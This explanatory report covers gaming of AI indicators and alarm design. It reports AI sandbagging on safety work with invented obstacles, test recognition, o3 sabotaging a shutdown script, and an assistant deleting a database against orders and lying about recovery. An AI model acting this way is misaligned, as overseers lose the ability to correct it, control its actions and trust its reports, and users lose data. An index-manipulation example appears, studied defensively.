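Futures traders' motive to game an indicator is unusually easy to quantify. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, asked for public comment on contracts whose value depends on the price of computing power. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) describes a fragmented market where most prices come from "opaque bilateral transactions", or private deals between one buyer and one seller. It also warns that dominant companies may have enough pricing power to manipulate the market.

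US exchanges may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. The CFTC therefore asks what would stop a provider of computing power from influencing an index by changing its posted price, moving capacity towards or away from a marketplace the index covers, or making or refusing deals while the index maker is collecting prices.

The request doesn't propose any rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let’s Break It Down*). It drew more than 100 responses (Srinivasan, 2026, *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands*). The exchange operator CME Group had planned to launch its first two contracts on 5 October, but on 21 September the CFTC extended its review of them by 45 days, to 9 November (金融界, 2026, *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变*). On 18 November other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval for their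 own contracts (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

People may already be able to bet on compute prices elsewhere. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive objected to the long review, arguing that Kalshi, a prediction market, already offered a similar product.

A simple example shows why the CFTC is concerned. A provider has a 10% weight in an index and rents out $5 million of computing power during the month that determines the futures' final value. It takes a $100 million futures position that gains if the index falls. At $2.74 an hour, each of the 730-hour contracts in CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) is worth about $2,000, so the provider needs about 50,000 of them. It then cuts its price by 20%:

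- fall in the index = 10% × 20% = 2%
- gain on the futures = 2% × $100 million = $2 million
- cost of the discount = 20% × $5 million = $1 million

The provider makes a $1 million profit, assuming its price started close to the index and rivals don't react. If they matched the cut, the index would fall further and the provider would gain more.

The size of the cut doesn't determine whether the scheme pays, because the gain and the cost both grow in proportion to it. The scheme pays whenever:

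weight in the index × futures position > rentals at the reduced price

Here the left side is $10 million and the right side is $5 million. The right side could be zero, because on-demand H100s were sold out in February 2026 and a provider could have changed the price it advertised to new customers without renting any chips at that price. An index built on posted prices is therefore easiest to manipulate during a shortage, when people most want to know the true price.

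Each of the main safeguards changes one part of this calculation.

| Safeguard | Effect in the example | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Cap each provider's weight at 4% | Gain falls to $0.8 million, less than the discount costs | The index underrepresents the largest providers |
| Limit futures positions to $40 million | Gain falls to $0.8 million | A provider may trade through other firms or exchanges |
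| Average prices over a month, not one day | The discount costs $1 million instead of about $33,000 | The index responds more slowly |
| Count completed rentals, not posted prices | The provider must actually rent out chips at a discount | Most deals are private, and two firms can arrange a sham one |

Other common safeguards are weaker than they look. SemiAnalysis's index rejects implausibly large jumps, but a provider could cut its price by 20% in five steps of about 4.4% each. Using a median instead of an average helps only if there are many similar prices. Suppose five providers charge $2.40, $2.60, $2.74, $2.90 and $3.10. If the one charging $2.90 cuts its price by 20%, the median falls by about 5%, from $2.74 to $2.60, while the average falls by about 4%.

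Supervision can catch some manipulation that an index's formula misses. The CFTC asks whether an exchange should have to share information with every provider whose prices enter the index. This could reveal that a provider held a large futures position when it cut its price. An advocacy group that wants the contracts approved has also proposed market surveillance, limits on positions and borrowing, and disclosure of how each index works, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures* (2026).

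Wong and Graham (2026), in *GPU compute derivatives are put to the test*, compare the new indexes with interest-rate benchmarks that ran into trouble earlier. The best-known case is LIBOR, the average of what a panel of banks said they would have to pay to borrow from one another. Although the calculation left out the highest and lowest quarters of the banks' figures, traders persuaded colleagues to submit numbers that suited their trading positions, and in the 2007–08 financial crisis some banks reported low rates to look healthier than they were. Barclays paid about $450 million in 2012 to settle US and British investigations, and regulators later replaced LIBOR with benchmarks based mainly on actual transactions. AI developers are more like the banks that wanted to look healthy than like the traders, because they can gain from a misleading figure without trading anything.

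A 2% distortion is a minor problem for someone using rents as an early warning, because shortages and cryptocurrency mining have moved rents much further. Manipulation matters more if the alarm is set to go off at a fixed price and the index is close to that price.

Futures could do more damage by leading providers to publish less. The CFTC asks whether a futures contract would affect providers' willingness to post prices or disclose how much of their capacity is in use. If several large providers stopped posting prices, analysts would lose data they now get for free.

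### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers can distort a score by choosing which results to show, even if they falsify nothing. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models. The votes determine a public ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons, involving 243 models, and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4.

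The regressional form of Goodhart's law explains part of the benefit of picking the highest-scoring version. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Fresh votes after release would remove this upward bias, but not the advantage of picking the version whose style Arena's voters like, and that style may not make it any better at real work.

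Developers can also use Arena data to learn what voters like. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all Arena data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from similar prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. They suggest that some of the problems built up gradually through concessions to large developers.

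The researchers proposed that Arena publish every score permanently and limit private testing, for example to three versions at a time. The site has changed in some ways since early 2025, but its operators rejected the main proposal, arguing that scores for unreleased models would be of little use to people who couldn't try those models. They had already promised stricter rules in April 2025, after Meta publicised the second-place score of a special version of Llama 4. The version Meta released ranked 32nd. The operators have since formed a company that sells evaluation services to AI developers, so its customers can include companies it ranks.

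Selective publication mainly affects the level of a score. If a developer always tests 27 versions and publishes the best score, each result is about 20 points too high, but the difference between this year's and last year's is about right. A developer that moves from testing one version to testing 27 will seem to gain 20 points. A company that wanted to look safe could instead test 27 versions for hacking ability and report the lowest score.

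### Models that hold back or recognise a test

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied what happens when training relies too heavily on an imperfect measure of quality. It left out the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, in which a model deliberately manipulates the measure. The models of the time were too weak to do this, but evaluators can no longer assume the same of current models.

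OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as capabilities research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly failed to detect this behavior.

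A test score therefore depends on what a model will do as well as what it can do. If 16% is Astra's real ability, the safety version understated it by more than a third. Trends can be even more misleading, because the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap between the two versions. Suppose Sol had scored 12% on both. Someone who used only the safety version would have reported a decline from 12% to 10% when ability had risen from 12% to 16%.

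OpenAI found the gap by describing the same work in two ways, and other evaluators could do the same in tests of dangerous capabilities. But this method detects only the differences the evaluator thought to test, and a model that held back equally on both versions would show no gap. The drop was also associated with ethical doubts about the work, so the gap might be larger or smaller for other tasks the model objects to, such as designing a weapon.

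Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The best model's area under the ROC curve was 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. Newer models are probably better at this. The second International AI Safety Report (February 2026) concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

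This matters most for tests of behaviour, such as how often an agent cheats. If a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, then:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Real rate of cheating | 3% | 5% |
| Share of tests recognised | 20% | 60% |
| Measured rate | 2.4% | 2.0% |

In this invented example, cheating becomes more common while the measured rate falls. Evaluators can make tests more realistic or build them from records of real use, but neither method shows how many tests a model still recognises. They can also ask the model whether it recognised a test, or check its written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A falling rate of bad behaviour is only weak evidence of improvement unless data from actual use show the same fall.

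### What the defences cost

Random audits make false reports risky. Suppose a developer submits 30 test results a year and three are false. An auditor who repeats five tests at random has a 43% chance of picking at least one of the false results, and repeating ten raises the chance to 72%. Repeating tests takes computing power and skilled staff, and auditors may need access to unreleased models, which creates another way to steal them. An audit also fails if the model performs below its ability in both the original test and the repeat. Someone may also have to read private material, as with random audits of usage data.

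Audits deter false reports only if the penalty is large enough. If a false score lets a developer release a model early and earn an extra $100 million, and the chance of detection is 43%, the fine would have to exceed about $233 million. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. The European Union can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. But large fines can also encourage companies to skip tests, because a company that never runs a test can't misreport the result. The law should therefore punish skipped tests as well as false statements, but not bad results.

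Physical measures are harder to fake than reported figures. A developer can invent a usage figure in minutes, but it can't cheaply build an empty data centre with working power lines and cooling. But a building shows only how much computing a company could do, and satellite images and site visits cost money. Physical evidence can also mislead if observers see only what they are meant to see. At a Soviet air show in 1955, the same bombers reportedly flew past more than once, and US analysts greatly overestimated how many the Soviet Union had. Analysts later corrected the estimate using photographs from spy planes, which covered the airfields and not just the display.

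If an indicator draws on several independent sources, a cheat has to make them all agree. A developer hiding a large training run might have to disguise its chip purchases, its electricity use and its hiring. The sources must have different weaknesses, though. Manheim observes that testing students in more subjects does nothing to prevent cheating if they can cheat on every test. Each added source also needs its own checks, and sources will sometimes disagree even when nobody is cheating, so investigators will spend time on innocent discrepancies.

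Keeping an index's weights secret makes manipulation harder to plan. The provider in the earlier example would lose $400,000 if its weight turned out to be 3% instead of 10%. But secrecy prevents outsiders from finding mistakes or checking whether the index maker has changed its method to suit a client. The index maker's staff would still know the weights and could trade on them or sell them. Manheim warns that such secrets leak over time, as people work out from repeated results what an index rewards. Secret weights would also be hard to reconcile with the CFTC's guidance that a futures contract's rules should fully explain how the final price is calculated.

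One compromise is to publish the rules in advance but leave part of the outcome to chance. An index maker could announce that it will use prices from 50 random hours each month, draw the hours after the month ends, and publish them with the prices. A provider would have to keep its price low all month to be sure of moving the index, and anyone could check the calculation afterwards. This method adds some random variation and a delay of up to a month. Similarly, an evaluator could keep test questions private while they are in use and publish them once they are retired, but outsiders would then find any faulty questions too late to correct the decisions based on them.

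The cheapest defence is to try to game an indicator before adopting it, which Manheim calls "pre-gaming". The organisation could ask a small team to find the cheapest way to move each series by 20% without changing the capability or risk it tracks. Moving a count of online complaints might take a few hundred dollars' worth of AI-written messages, while moving a satellite estimate of data-centre capacity might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If someone could gain more from moving a series than it would cost to move, the series needs an audit or a second source before anyone relies on it.

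## From several indicators to one warning

An organisation that watches several indicators will usually see some rise while others stay flat or fall. It needs a rule for combining them, and it should decide in advance what to do when the combined reading points to danger.

### A weighted composite

The best-known composite is the US Leading Economic Index, which the Conference Board, a business research group, publishes monthly. It combines ten series, including building permits, new claims for unemployment insurance and share prices. It leads turning points in the economy by around seven months, according to the Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Edged Up in July* (2026).

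Some series vary much more than others, so an analyst should divide each change by the usual size of that series' changes before averaging. Here is an invented month for three AI series:

| Series | Change | Usual monthly variation | Standardised change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year chip rents | +12% | 6% | +2 |
| Research job adverts | +15% | 15% | +1 |
| Incident reports | −30% | 30% | −1 |

The plain average of the changes is −1%, which looks like a slight fall, because the erratic incident count outweighs the other two indicators. Standardising the changes before averaging them gives +0.67, a clear rise.

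A worse fault, which no adjustment can fix, is that this composite combines indicators of capability (rents and adverts) with an indicator of harm (incident reports). A fall in one doesn't offset a rise in the other, so a composite should include only indicators of the same target quantity.

Choosing the weights is also difficult. Economists can check theirs against about a dozen American recessions since 1945, while AI has had only one or two clear accelerations. With so few events, weights fitted to the past would mostly reflect chance, so equal weights are probably safer.

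Even with decades of data, the economists' index raises apparent false alarms. The Conference Board's *Leading Economic Index® (LEI) for the US Declined in March* (2026) notes that the index triggered its recession signal in September 2025. A separate index of current conditions was flat over the six months to January 2026 and then grew 0.5% in the next six. By August the Conference Board expected the economy to keep expanding, with business investment in AI driving the growth. Four of the leading index's ten components concern manufacturing, which may partly explain the apparent false alarm. A composite for AI would probably go out of date much faster.

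### Counting the series that rise

A diffusion index is the share of series moving in a given direction. The Conference Board uses one alongside its composite index. It signals a recession only when the composite is shrinking at an annual rate of more than 4.3% over six months and no more than half the components are strengthening. Because both conditions must hold, a collapse in one component can't trigger the signal by itself.

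Most AI series rise nearly all the time, so an analyst would have to count how many are growing faster than their own recent trend. If six independent series each had an even chance of beating its trend in a given month, at least five would do so in about 11% of months, but if one cause moved all six together, at least five would do so in half of all months.

A count is hard to manipulate, because someone who distorts one series changes the total by only one. But it ignores how far each series moves. A series that doubles adds no more to the total than one that beats its trend by 1%, so a leap in hacking ability like that of Claude Mythos Preview might add only one point.

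### Updating a probability

Bayesian updating starts with a probability and revises it as signals arrive. The strength of a signal is its likelihood ratio, which is its hit rate divided by its false-alarm rate. An indicator with an 80% hit rate and a 20% false-alarm rate has a ratio of 4, and one with rates of 60% and 20% has a ratio of 3.

Suppose an analyst gives a 5% chance that a developer's next model will be dangerously good at hacking, and both indicators then signal. If they are independent, the calculation is:

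- odds before the signals = 5% ÷ 95% = 0.053
- odds after both = 0.053 × 4 × 3 = 0.63
- probability = 0.63 ÷ (1 + 0.63) = 39%

If the second indicator only repeats the first, it adds no information. The odds rise only once, to 0.053 × 4 = 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. Counting the repeated signal as new evidence would more than double that estimate.

Most pairs fall somewhere in between. Suppose that half of the first indicator's false alarms are accompanied by one from the second, because the same news story moves both. If the second still has a 60% chance of signalling before a real jump, its ratio given the first is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and the probability comes to 20%.

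The absence of a signal is also evidence, although people often ignore it. The second indicator gives no signal before 40% of jumps and in 80% of quiet periods, a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If the first indicator signals and the second doesn't, the probability of a jump is about 10%, provided the two are independent.

The method's weakness is that nobody knows the likelihood ratios of AI proxies precisely. If the first ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 6 and the second from 1 to 3, the resulting probability could be anywhere from 10% to 49%. An analyst should publish that range, because "39%" alone would look much more exact than it is.

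### Which proxies share causes

| Shared cause | Series it tends to move together | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Chip rents, data-centre construction, job adverts, staff totals | Capability tests by an outside evaluator |
| Media attention | Incident counts, complaints, social media posts, public forecasts | Decoy servers, random audits of conversations |
| Release of a popular model | Token counts, revenue, chip rents, incident counts | Tests of unreleased models |
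| AI writing tools | Preprint counts, posts and written complaints | Counts of organisations, physical measurements |

A large funding round could raise rents, adverts and construction within months. An analyst who multiplied the likelihood ratios for all three would count the funding round three times. A simple precaution is to group the series by their most likely common cause and count only the strongest signal from each group. This discards some real information, but counting the same evidence more than once is worse for anyone about to make an expensive decision.

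### When a probability justifies action

Suppose an action costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss of *L* if it is. Doing nothing costs *L* with probability *p*, an average of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper on average when:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

If restricting a model for several months costs $50 million and would prevent a $200 million loss, the threshold is 25%. In the earlier example, the developer should act if the two signals are independent (39%) but not if the second repeats the first (17%).

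A false alarm also costs credibility, because people who acted on it for nothing will be slower to act on the next. If each false alarm reduced compliance by a fifth, a company that obeyed 90% of warnings at the start would obey only 29% after five. An analyst can add this harm, *R*, to the cost of being wrong:

*p* > (*C* + *R*) ÷ (*L* + *R*)

With *R* at $30 million, the threshold rises from 25% to about 35%.

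Irreversible harm, however, is a reason to act early. A company can still release a model after a month's delay, but it can't recall one whose files thousands of people have downloaded. This favours cheap, reversible steps that allow time for a better measurement. At a 17% chance of danger, doing nothing has an expected cost of about $35 million, and the full restriction costs $50 million. Suppose that delaying the release for a month costs $8 million and allows a perfect retest. The developer would then pay for the restriction only if the retest confirmed the danger, so the expected cost is $8 million + 17% × $50 million, or about $17 million. Real tests are imperfect, which reduces the saving, but the saving here is large enough to allow for considerable error.

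The formula is less useful when the possible loss is human extinction, because *L* is then so large that almost any probability seems to justify almost any precaution. Whether the precaution would prevent the loss matters more. If a rival would take the same risk a month later, one company's restraint prevents much less than it seems to.

### An alarm for a change in trend

Some dangers appear as a run of readings slightly above trend, none of which is alarming alone. A cumulative-sum alarm, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up these small surprises. Let *z*(*t*) be the amount by which growth in month *t* exceeds its expected value, in standard deviations. The running total is:

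*S*(*t*) = the larger of 0 and *S*(*t*−1) + *z*(*t*) − *k*

The allowance *k*, often 0.5, stops ordinary noise from building up. The alarm goes off when *S* passes a limit *h*. With *h* set at 4:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise, *z* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Running total, *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 4.1 |

The alarm sounds in month 7, although no single reading reached two standard deviations.

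With these settings and independent monthly readings, false alarms would come about 28 years apart on average, and the alarm would take about eight months to detect a lasting rise of one standard deviation. A capability that doubles every 3.6 months would grow nearly fivefold in eight months. Lowering *h* to 3 would shorten detection to about six months but produce a false alarm about every ten years. With that setting, running the alarm on six independent series would produce a false alarm about every 20 months.

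The method needs an expected growth rate, which the analyst must calculate from earlier data. It will also give more false alarms if one high reading tends to follow another, as is common in AI data.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence services face a similar problem when they try to foresee an attack. During the Cold War, American analysts developed a method called indications and warning to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. They listed what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watched for those steps.

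*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, applies the method to AI. It defines loss of control as a situation in which an AI system exceeds its authorised limits and its operators can no longer stop it or undo the results.

They distinguish an indicator, which is a possible behaviour that would suggest movement towards loss of control, from an indication, which is documented evidence that the behaviour has occurred. For example, "avoids being shut down" is an indicator, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs is an indication. The distinction guards against treating a plausible story as an observation, and against deciding only afterwards that an odd event was a warning.

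The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of a goal that training instilled by mistake, and gradual drift in behaviour. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues then propose six levels of warning:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indications anywhere |
| 1 | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in deployed systems, or several research findings on one indicator |
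| 3 | Consistent incidents across deployments, or two indicators in one system |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and harm is widespread |

The scale is easy to explain to officials, but its criteria are too loose to serve as a trigger. In 2025 a coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely said nobody could restore the data. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the event isolated and quickly contained, which suggests level 2. But they also find three indicators in it, along with concealment and harm, which match most of the criteria for level 4. They don't explain how many criteria a case must meet.

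The Hugging Face break-in would also be hard to place, because it began in a test and harmed an outside company. Separate scores for severity, frequency and setting would avoid most of these problems.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, but they argue that even a 5% chance of the worst outcome should make loss of control a security priority. By the formula above, this holds for any measure that costs less than a twentieth of the loss it prevents. Monitoring and emergency planning easily qualify. A long halt to AI development might too, but someone would have to show that it would prevent the loss.

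### If-then commitments

A warning is more likely to lead to action if people have agreed on the action beforehand. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, certain safeguards must be in place, and that the developer will delay the model if necessary. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, calls the triggering capability a tripwire and proposes six:

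- advising a non-expert on how to make and release a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state to deploy far more damaging weapons of this kind
- making professional persuasion much more cost-effective
- greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

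Karnofsky looked for capabilities that might arrive fairly soon and could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe costing at least $10 billion. The safeguards against them should also be hard to put in place. If a safeguard is quick and cheap, a developer should adopt it without waiting for a trigger.

Each tripwire also needs a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could practically run. For the first tripwire, a model might have to guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making such a weapon. Developers can then design tests that are easier to run and that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass. Failing one of these tests is evidence that a model lacks the dangerous capability. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but no practical test could show that, so Karnofsky would have the developer assume a strong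 possibility of danger.

Anthropic adopted commitments of this kind in 2023, in its Responsible Scaling Policy. By May 2025 its models were passing most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, and it activated stricter safeguards. It couldn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic (2026) reports that it supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results remained ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

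In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its hard commitments with public goals, against which it grades itself, and promised risk reports every three to six months. Karnofsky, who had joined the company and led the change, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). The old policy had helped by bringing many departments together to make the models harder to misuse for weapons, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. But the next set of safeguards would probably have required a pause, perhaps of several years. He thinks a unilateral pause would probably have looked like a false alarm while the evidence was ambiguous. He also thinks rigid promises can lead staff to satisfy the letter of a rule that no longer makes sense.

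Triggers with burdensome consequences can also distort the measurement. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, reports Anthropic's argument that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold.

Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change also dropped Anthropic's commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Under a flexible policy, the people with the most to lose from a delay can decide whether a warning counts after it has occurred. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further versions by 8 July, so an outsider relying on any particular rule should check that it still exists.

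Both sides have a point, and the cost-loss rule suggests a compromise. Anthropic's stricter safeguards of 2025 were manageable, so it made sense to adopt them once the company could no longer rule out the danger. A pause of several years is far more burdensome and needs stronger evidence. A commitment could therefore have two triggers. If a company could not show that the risk was low, it would have to adopt the less burdensome safeguards and get an outside review. Positive evidence of high risk would require the more burdensome ones. For either trigger to work, someone outside the company would have to judge whether the model had reached it.

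### When a valid signal comes too late

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough research note, proposes a warning for one of the most dangerous changes, AI speeding up AI research. The warning covers progress from software (better algorithms, data and ways of using models), not from more chips. The danger threshold is AI that could make software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If a developer used to halve the computing power needed for a given capability every 12 months, it would then halve it every four months.

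The warning sign is a doubling of the pace, to three years' worth of progress in 18 months, when AI is plausibly responsible. Developers would measure progress every two months and pause if the warning sign appeared, unless they already had strong protections. The long window prevents one lucky breakthrough from triggering the warning. If AI is very likely the cause, Forethought would accept one year's worth of progress in six months as the warning sign.

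This is a sensible indicator because it measures the feared change itself at an earlier stage. Whether it comes early enough depends on how suddenly progress accelerates. Suppose the pace starts at its old level and then grows exponentially:

| Time for the pace to double | Danger threshold reached | Notice from 18-month window | Notice from 6-month window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | Month 38 | 5 months | 11 months |
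| 12 months | Month 19 | 1 month too late | 4 months |
| 6 months | Month 10 | 4 months too late | Less than 1 month |

The 18-month window gives late warnings because it averages the fast recent months with slow earlier ones. Measuring every two months can reduce each figure by up to two more months.

Forethought recognises that this sign would fail if progress accelerated suddenly, so it adds a test of whether AI can do research tasks unaided. A developer might argue, for instance, that a model unable to do five of ten chosen tasks couldn't speed up progress much. The test has to be easy enough that any model able to triple the pace of progress would pass it. A test that easy is likely to raise false alarms, so a developer whose model passes might pause and investigate with a few staff before deciding.

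Even a clear measurement can be too imprecise to settle a decision. METR estimated a roughly twofold acceleration at Anthropic, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Forethought uses a different baseline and measures a different quantity, but an interval that wide would run from well below its warning sign to its danger threshold.

What matters is the time left for the response:

time to spare = notice − time to confirm − time to decide − time to carry out the response

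If an indicator gives five months' notice, and confirming the warning takes two months and deciding what to do takes one, only two months remain to act. Forethought wants security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky sees no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause or something like it. Refining the indicator could not close that gap. Developers would have to begin the slow work on a much weaker signal and leave only quick steps, such as restricting access, for the final alarm.

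### Who should see the data

The best early signals come from inside companies, and people who want better monitoring disagree about who should receive them.

Cotra argues, according to Mogensen and Stockton, that the data should be published because researchers are still working out which indicators matter and need an open scientific discussion to interpret them. The main objection is that the data can reveal a company's strategy or weaknesses, so a company forced to publish them might measure less or describe its results vaguely.

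Confidential reporting to a government agency would answer much of that objection. Central banks already collect private data from financial institutions to judge risks to the whole system, and companies might tell an agency about an embarrassing incident that they would never make public. Chan and colleagues want governments to develop such systems, and suggest starting with data on AI's attempts to subvert research, its role in major decisions, and spending on computing. Cotra doubts that a small agency short of technical staff could interpret the data quickly or raise an alarm that others would believe, and asks how governments could have won support for measures against COVID-19 if no one else had seen the figures on its spread.

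Chan and colleagues suggest an industry-wide aggregate as one form of confidential reporting. As a compromise, companies would send their figures to a trusted body that publishes only the total or average, so the public could follow the trend without learning any company's secrets. Cotra objects that with so few frontier developers, people could guess which one was responsible for a change. With only two companies, each could work out the other's figure exactly from the average. An average can also hide the most important case, in which one company is far ahead. If AI does 60% of the research at one company and 10% at each of four others, the average is only 20%.

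The choice depends partly on whether it is harder to get the data or to interpret it. The evidence METR saw at Anthropic was ambiguous, which supports Cotra's case for letting more people examine such data. That case is weaker for details of a security flaw, because publishing them could help attackers and officials may need to act within hours. It would be reasonable to publish capability scores, misuse rates and broad measures of automation, and to report sensitive incidents confidentially. The agency should then have to announce any change in its warning level, with its reasons, within a few days.

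### A sample monitoring set

The following set keeps the targets separate. The numbers in the retirement rules are judgements, which a real programme would adjust after a trial.

| Series | Target | Cadence | Cross-check | Retirement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest internal score on a fixed hacking test | Dangerous capability | Every three months | An outside evaluator repeats a random selection | Add a harder test at 75% and retire this one at 90% |
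| Computing power needed to reach a fixed capability | Growth rate of capability | Every two months | Trials of how much faster people work with new models | Retire if two versions of the measure differ twofold for three readings |
| Share of code changes that AI mostly wrote and mostly reviewed | Weakening human oversight | Monthly | Defects found after review | Retire above 95%, when it has little room to rise |
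| Misuse rate, corrected with random audits | Misuse prevalence | Monthly | A second, independent detection method | Start a new series when the definition or classifier changes |
| Serious incidents per million agent sessions | Realised harm | Weekly | Decoy servers and legally required reports | Start a new series when reporting rules change |
| AI chips in use and under construction | Future growth of capability | Every three months | Satellite images compared with electricity use | Retire if it fails to improve on a trend forecast for two years |

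Indicators need retirement rules because organisations tend to keep a familiar chart long after it has stopped being informative. An old series and its replacement should run side by side, as with a provider's classifiers, in this case for at least two readings.

Suppose the chip series rises above its expected path, with an assumed likelihood ratio of 1.5, and the computing power needed for a fixed capability then falls unusually fast, with a ratio of 4. Investment could have helped to cause both. If the ratio of 4 already allows for that, the two signals together raise a 5% prior to 24%. This is just under the 25% threshold for the $50 million restriction in the earlier example, but well above the threshold for a month's delay and a retest. The organisation should therefore order the retest now and start work on any safeguard that would take longer than a month to build.
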